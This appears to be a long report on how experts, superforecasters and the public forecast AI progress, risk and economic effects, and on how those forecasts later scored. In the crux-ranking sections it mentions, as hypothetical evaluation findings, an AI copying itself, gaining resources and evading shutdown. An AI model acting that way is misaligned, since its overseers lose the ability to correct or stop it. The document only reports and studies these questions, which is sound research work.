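The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

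### Economists, AI specialists and growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist and the median AI specialist agreed surprisingly closely. Like the median respondents in the other two groups, they expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

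An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2.0%. That would be a valuable improvement, but the four-year doubling Paul Christiano predicted requires growth of about 19% a year. The typical AI specialist in the study was therefore not forecasting an economic transformation as the central case.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement in the experts' growth forecasts came from different views of how the same AI progress would affect growth, rather than different views of how AI would progress. For example, suppose two experts both give a 20% chance to very rapid AI progress and expect 2% growth otherwise. If one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other expects 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%, a percentage point apart, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

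If that is right, evidence on what happens inside firms that adopt capable AI would do more to bring economic forecasts closer together than better measurements of AI systems, which would not help much. But the finding concerns growth, and is little help in predicting when AI could take over AI research, where the main dispute is about the pace of progress.

### A tournament built for persuasion

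Surveys record disagreements but aren't designed to resolve them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether argument could resolve them. From June to October, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in these subjects.

Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Questions about 2100 won't resolve in time to award prizes, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants'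 answers.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Yet the two groups were only five years apart on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with experts expecting it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. Months of argument did little to close the gaps, and the abstract of the tournament report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

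In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander wrote that the organisers had hoped to reach agreed estimates by combining specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill. He suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months shared with a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that teams wrote less as the months went by. These complaints were reasonable, so the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

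### Looking for cruxes

The new project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They chose the concerned group with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

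The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4.

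The project is more useful for its method of ranking cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and allotted about an hour each to four questions. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't.

A question's *value of information* is how much a person should expect its answer to change their estimate. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be found able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says she would raise her estimate to 28% if so. If not, she must lower it to 15.7% to be consistent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. By the study's standards, this question about copying and shutdown was a good one for someone in the concerned group.

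The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. In each case, "risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
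| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 26% | 2% | 0.5% |

Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if US growth averaged 4%, if AI wrote successful apps, or if the government required testing of AI systems. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk of catastrophe, and others thought 4% growth would not be very surprising.

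To find questions whose answers would bring two people's forecasts closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a *value of discrimination* for each of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the chance of this finding at 15%. Yael, who was concerned, put them at 22.9% and 31.5%. Yael's risk estimate would rise to 30.5% if evaluators made the finding and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay near 0.2% either way. The gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the finding, the researchers expected the question to close about 5% of the gap.

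The result depends on whose probability for the finding is right. On Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, which is still 22.7 points. On Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. People with consistent probabilities can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, so two people who agree about how likely an event is can't expect the outcome to narrow the gap between them. They can expect that only if they disagree about how likely the event is, because then one of them is likely to be surprised. A good crux is therefore an event that matters to both sides and that they predict differently.

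The same reasoning explains why the answers to some questions would widen the disagreement. If prominent safety researchers halved their estimates, most of the concerned group would become much less worried. But sceptics think this is very unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, the concerned group will become more worried.

### When the condition is about AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute later asked about something closer to AI timelines. In a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. To meet that threshold, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

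The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Supposing that AI would beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench had little effect, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

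This is the clearest case in which a possible test result brought the two sides together, and evaluators could obtain such a result within a few years. But the superforecasters moved toward the experts, whose median barely changed, and each median depends on a handful of people. METR warns that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also an unusual group. METR had invited them for their research experience or for forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

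The participants did not reach agreement on what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

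Some of this disagreement may come from how the question was worded. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. A question that stated what AI could do, as well as how fast it was improving, might have brought their answers closer together. But the two groups also disagreed about the world itself, since the superforecasters pointed to physical limits and to people's ability to intervene.

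### Why the sides stayed apart

The participants in the 2023 project disagreed less about powerful AI than their risk estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%.

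These answers suggest that the groups start with different views of how fast the world can change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that sceptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Both are base rates, and the disagreement over which to use resembles the one over electricity and Hanson's growth phases. This explanation also fits METR's pilot and the study of economic growth, where people disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it would arrive. But the same institute took part in all three projects, so they are not fully independent.

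The institute also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary pointed out that this can't yet count as a difference in worldview, because nobody has checked whether the same people trust such arguments on other subjects. Another thought the concerned group's position called for such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that no such break has happened before. A third replied that supporters of a complicated argument should see it as a strong sign of weakness if the argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This has some force, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did.

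Misunderstanding seems to be a smaller part of the explanation, because both sides could summarise most of the other's arguments. But the sceptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument about Carlsmith's report. The sceptics may therefore have understood the concerned group's individual arguments better than the way it framed the problem.

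Distrust of the other side's experts is harder to establish. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not move at all if safety researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that each side mainly trusts its own authorities, but a sceptic already at 0.1% has almost no room to go lower when researchers become less worried. A fairer test would ask what sceptics would do if respected researchers who had not been worried became worried. The concerned group said they would respond to superforecasters, giving a median risk of 28% if superforecasters became much more worried and 17% if they didn't.

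The cruxes also concern events before 2030, which limits what they can reveal about a risk that runs to 2100, particularly to people who expect dangerous AI in a later century. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%, so sceptics always expect to change their minds very little. The researchers also tested the questions one at a time, so they don't know how people would respond to several surprising events together, which might change their minds much more.

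The evidence best supports the explanation that people start with different views of how fast society can change, and that the timing of the cruxes makes those views hard to test. The timing problem is less serious for forecasts of when AI will transform research, because a finding about month-long research projects could come years before the date in dispute.

### What asking people adds

Experts who answer a survey usually arrive at a date by extending trends, comparing AI with past technologies or trusting a hunch. Asking 2,778 people doesn't make those methods better, and a forecaster who has already used METR's trend may count it twice by treating a survey as separate evidence.

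Experts can still contribute knowledge that the charts lack, such as which problems their laboratory has not solved with any method it has tried. A median date leaves out most of this knowledge, but the experts' written reasons keep more of it. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons from the panel. If several experts independently describe the same bottleneck, a modeller can add it to their model and see how far the date moves.

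Elicitation can also produce facts that no forecaster could work out alone. METR had to put the same conditional questions to both experts and superforecasters to learn that the two groups nearly agreed about month-long research projects, and that a result on RE-Bench would do little to resolve their disagreement. Evaluators can use that finding to decide which test is worth building, even if neither group's probabilities are any good.

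## How forecasts of AI have scored

By late 2026, enough forecasts about AI had reached their dates for people to start scoring them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found more mixed results for 421 people who had made forecasts about that year in a survey.

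The table combines their results with forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the AI Impacts surveys, the *AI 2027* scenario and some well-known public statements. FrontierMath tests AI on very hard maths problems, SWE-bench Verified on small repairs to real software, Cybench on tasks from professional hacking contests, and LiveCodeBench Pro on competitive programming problems.

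| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI writes a good high-school history essay in 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same, in 2025 | 2023 | Too slow |
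| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 | Unverified |
| Aidan McLau | 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | None did | Too fast |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right |
| The same | The same | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too fast |
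| The same | The same | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too slow |
| The same | The same | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Benjamin Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Panel's experts | Late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Panel's experts | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 h 6 min by 8 May | Open |
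| Panel's superforecasters | 2025–26 | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion | Close |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists within five years | Number of US radiologists grew | Too fast, on one reading |
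| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 | Scorers say they didn't | Too fast, but hedged |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Scorers say it didn't | Too fast |
| Most forecasters | 2025 | No large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None so far | Right so far |

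### Outcomes that are less certain than they look

Todd writes that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%. The 33% figure is the right one here because the panel's question was about the hard problems. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, 53% is the best model's score on medium problems, and no model solved any hard ones. Todd may have taken the figure for the wrong difficulty level. His conclusion still holds, because 33% is above the 23% he had forecast for the end of 2026, and the median expert didn't expect 33% until the end of 2030.

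But the 33% figure is also uncertain. One of the institute's readers pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, so a 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem but had solved three between them, so the field as a whole progressed less than the best single score did.

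The time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was still open in May. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is above the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. The copy of METR's chart that Naam published shows the model at about four hours, which would exceed all three forecasts with most of the year left.

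The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by December 2027. His Brier score on that question will be 0.86 if the proof holds and 0.005 if no AI solves one in time. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the proof and that doing so could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If those claims hold up, the researchers' date of 2054 may look far too late even if this proof fails.

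### Where the forecasters fell short

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. With the Olympiad included, the superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7% and the experts' averaged 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

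The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was mainly in AI.

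The 421 respondents in Epoch AI's analysis did much better on benchmarks, though they were an unusual group. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, had recruited them mostly through its own newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the correct figure was $6.4 billion. But many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

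The forecasters were also poor at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to show much. In contrast, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

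Todd says his forecasts were too low mainly because growth sped up in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster growth continued. He also says he misread low scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath scores show how much extending a trend can depend on the starting point. GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in the benchmark's first three tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math*, so AI had already beaten Todd's forecast for 2026 before the year began. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a forecaster might extend the trend in the odds of solving a problem rather than in the percentage solved. During 2025 the best score rose from 24% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by 2.2, and another such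 year would give 60%. But the 24% came from OpenAI's o3 model, announced at the end of 2024. Starting from the earlier score of 2%, the odds rose 34-fold, and another such rise would give 96%. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026, but only hindsight shows that the earlier starting point was better.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027. For each numerical prediction, its staff estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. The group averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The grade is easier to trust because this method lowered it. The average over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%.

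The accuracy of the scenario's individual predictions varied widely. It predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose only about a fifth as much. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error. People who saw the graph in 2025 would reasonably have taken it for the prediction.

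The forecast for AI's uplift to software research got the lowest grade, 17%. When a critic at Second Thoughts cited that figure, one of the graders replied that it was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of uplift at the start of the forecast. Suppose forecasters think uplift is 1.3 and predict it will be 1.5 a year later. At the end of the year, they decide that it was really 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. Uplift rose by as much as they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 1.3, it has not risen.

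In August Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lagged badly. They also listed clear misses. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey question to measure it. That may be true, but a forecast can't be scored fairly if the measure is changed after a miss.

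Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Some of its authors deserve more of that credit than others. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that his own median was later. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had also done well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists its errors. American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

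### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would have AGI, by which he meant a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. Someone else predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best was 37.2%. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

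Taylor and Todd reach opposite conclusions about much the same period because they looked at different people. Most of Todd's forecasters answered questions they were given, while most of Taylor's volunteered a striking claim, and Taylor warns that people who do so are more likely to expect impressive results soon. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the panel's forecasts were far below AI company leaders' warnings, and so far events have mostly fallen between the two.

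Amodei's prediction about code was premature rather than baseless. Observer (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code was saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Taken at face value, that puts the prediction about four months late at one company. But Taylor doesn't accept lines of code as the relevant measure, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figure. Todd suggests that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. This rule is loose, because it fits any result from on time to a year late. Two more predictions can be checked soon. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, and Musk predicted in 2025 that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or, failing that, "next year for sure".

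Hinton's forecast is older and harder to judge. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. It was published by AI Forecast Ledger, a small anonymous project that uses AI models to check its verdicts. The growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether a program could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, which he also predicted.

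### Little change in the economy so far

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports none. Observer argues that AI is already raising unemployment among recent US graduates by taking over entry-level tasks. It cites their unemployment rate of 5.7% at the end of 2025, against 4.4% overall. These figures can't establish that AI is the cause, because they don't separate graduates in jobs that AI can do from graduates in other jobs.

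The GDP forecast deserves only modest credit, since national economies usually change little over a year or two. People can also be right about GDP and still underestimate the growth of AI products. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, and AI revenue grew far faster than expected.

### What the scores say about methods

Forecasters who expected growth to return to its slower pre-2024 rate guessed too low, and those who extended the recent trend did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that people who underestimated Cybench scores often hadn't extended the existing trend, and had reasoned instead that the tasks looked hard or that companies wouldn't want to report high scores. Individual participants in the tournament likewise failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median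 of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute cautions that the rules benefited from questions about rare events and quantities that change slowly, so this is weaker evidence about AI than about forecasting in general.

Crowds also seem to forecast AI less well than other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The platform's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

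None of this compares explicit models with unaided judgment, because few of the forecasters recorded how they reached their numbers. The best-documented case is Lifland's. His model gave 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved the date to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but his group's November forecast makes 2028 look better. The milestone hasn't arrived, so neither date can be scored yet.

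### What a good score is worth

Many of the scored questions overlap, so their results are not independent evidence. If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models could have caused all four. If the least likely result, the Olympiad gold, could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone. Superforecasters put that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, a factor of less than four. The right factor is somewhere between these two. FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes claim add less evidence than two unrelated results would, since they too are about mathematics.

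Benchmarks are also a biased sample of the tasks AI might do. Researchers build them for tasks on which current systems score low but might soon improve, and forecasters prefer questions that will resolve within a year or two. Fewer such questions cover tasks like managing a team or repairing a roof, where slow progress would give cautious forecasters better scores.

A few fast years can make bold forecasters look skilled, just as quiet years did for people who expected no nuclear war. The AI Impacts surveys show how luck can produce a good record. In 2016 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Alexander, grading them in 2023, found six too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came before their median dates and none after, and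 eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. ChatGPT reached five of them within three months, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. They also gave 2027 as the date when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series, a level it had reached in 2019.

Alexander thinks people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. Someone who always says "seven years" is exactly right if asked seven years before the event, but six years too late if asked one year before. The data partly fit this explanation, because the typical milestone date moved three years later during the six years between the surveys. The 2016 forecasts may also look worse with time. The researchers surveyed that year expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, which was forty years too late if OpenAI's claims hold up.

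Accuracy over a year or two also does not show who is right about the long run. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Among Epoch AI's 421 respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had put transformative AI around 2050, came third.

### Claims that nobody can score

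On AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when they are unlikely. Altman wrote only that agents might join the workforce, which someone who gave it a 10% chance could also have written. Other forecasts sound precise but turn out to be ambiguous when they come due. Taylor's list includes a prediction that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours by then, which suggests the prediction was right, but Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours suggests it was wrong. Neither figure measures how long the AI itself can work.

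AI Forecast Ledger records only one hit, the Olympiad gold, which it credits to Yudkowsky because he bet on it against Paul Christiano. The bet shows that Yudkowsky thought the result more likely than Christiano did, but he may still have thought it unlikely.

The same difficulty affects the dispute over who was right about Cotra's report. Cotra gave a median and probabilities for other years, so anyone can score her forecast. Yudkowsky says he told her that neither of them knew when transformative AI would arrive, that her premises were false, and that her dates were, if anything, too late. He thinks saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own by betting with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030, tweeting about children not living to see kindergarten, and objecting much more to late forecasts than to very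 early ones. The critic inferred a median between 2028 and 2030, and argued that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have been worse than Cotra's stated one.

The critic is right that Yudkowsky risked less. His "too late" will be correct if transformative AI arrives in any year before 2050, whereas Cotra's 10% chance by 2031 will earn her a Brier score of 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. But Yudkowsky never forecast the median that others pieced together from a bet and some tweets. Taylor lists under 2030 Yudkowsky's remark that five years until the end of humanity was "a lot of time", and notes that he called it partly a joke. A scorer can fairly hold him only to a better than even chance of transformative AI before 2050. Anyone who wants a more precise forecast from a critic like him has to ask for a probability and a year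 before the outcome is known, because afterwards people will interpret the old remarks to fit what happened.
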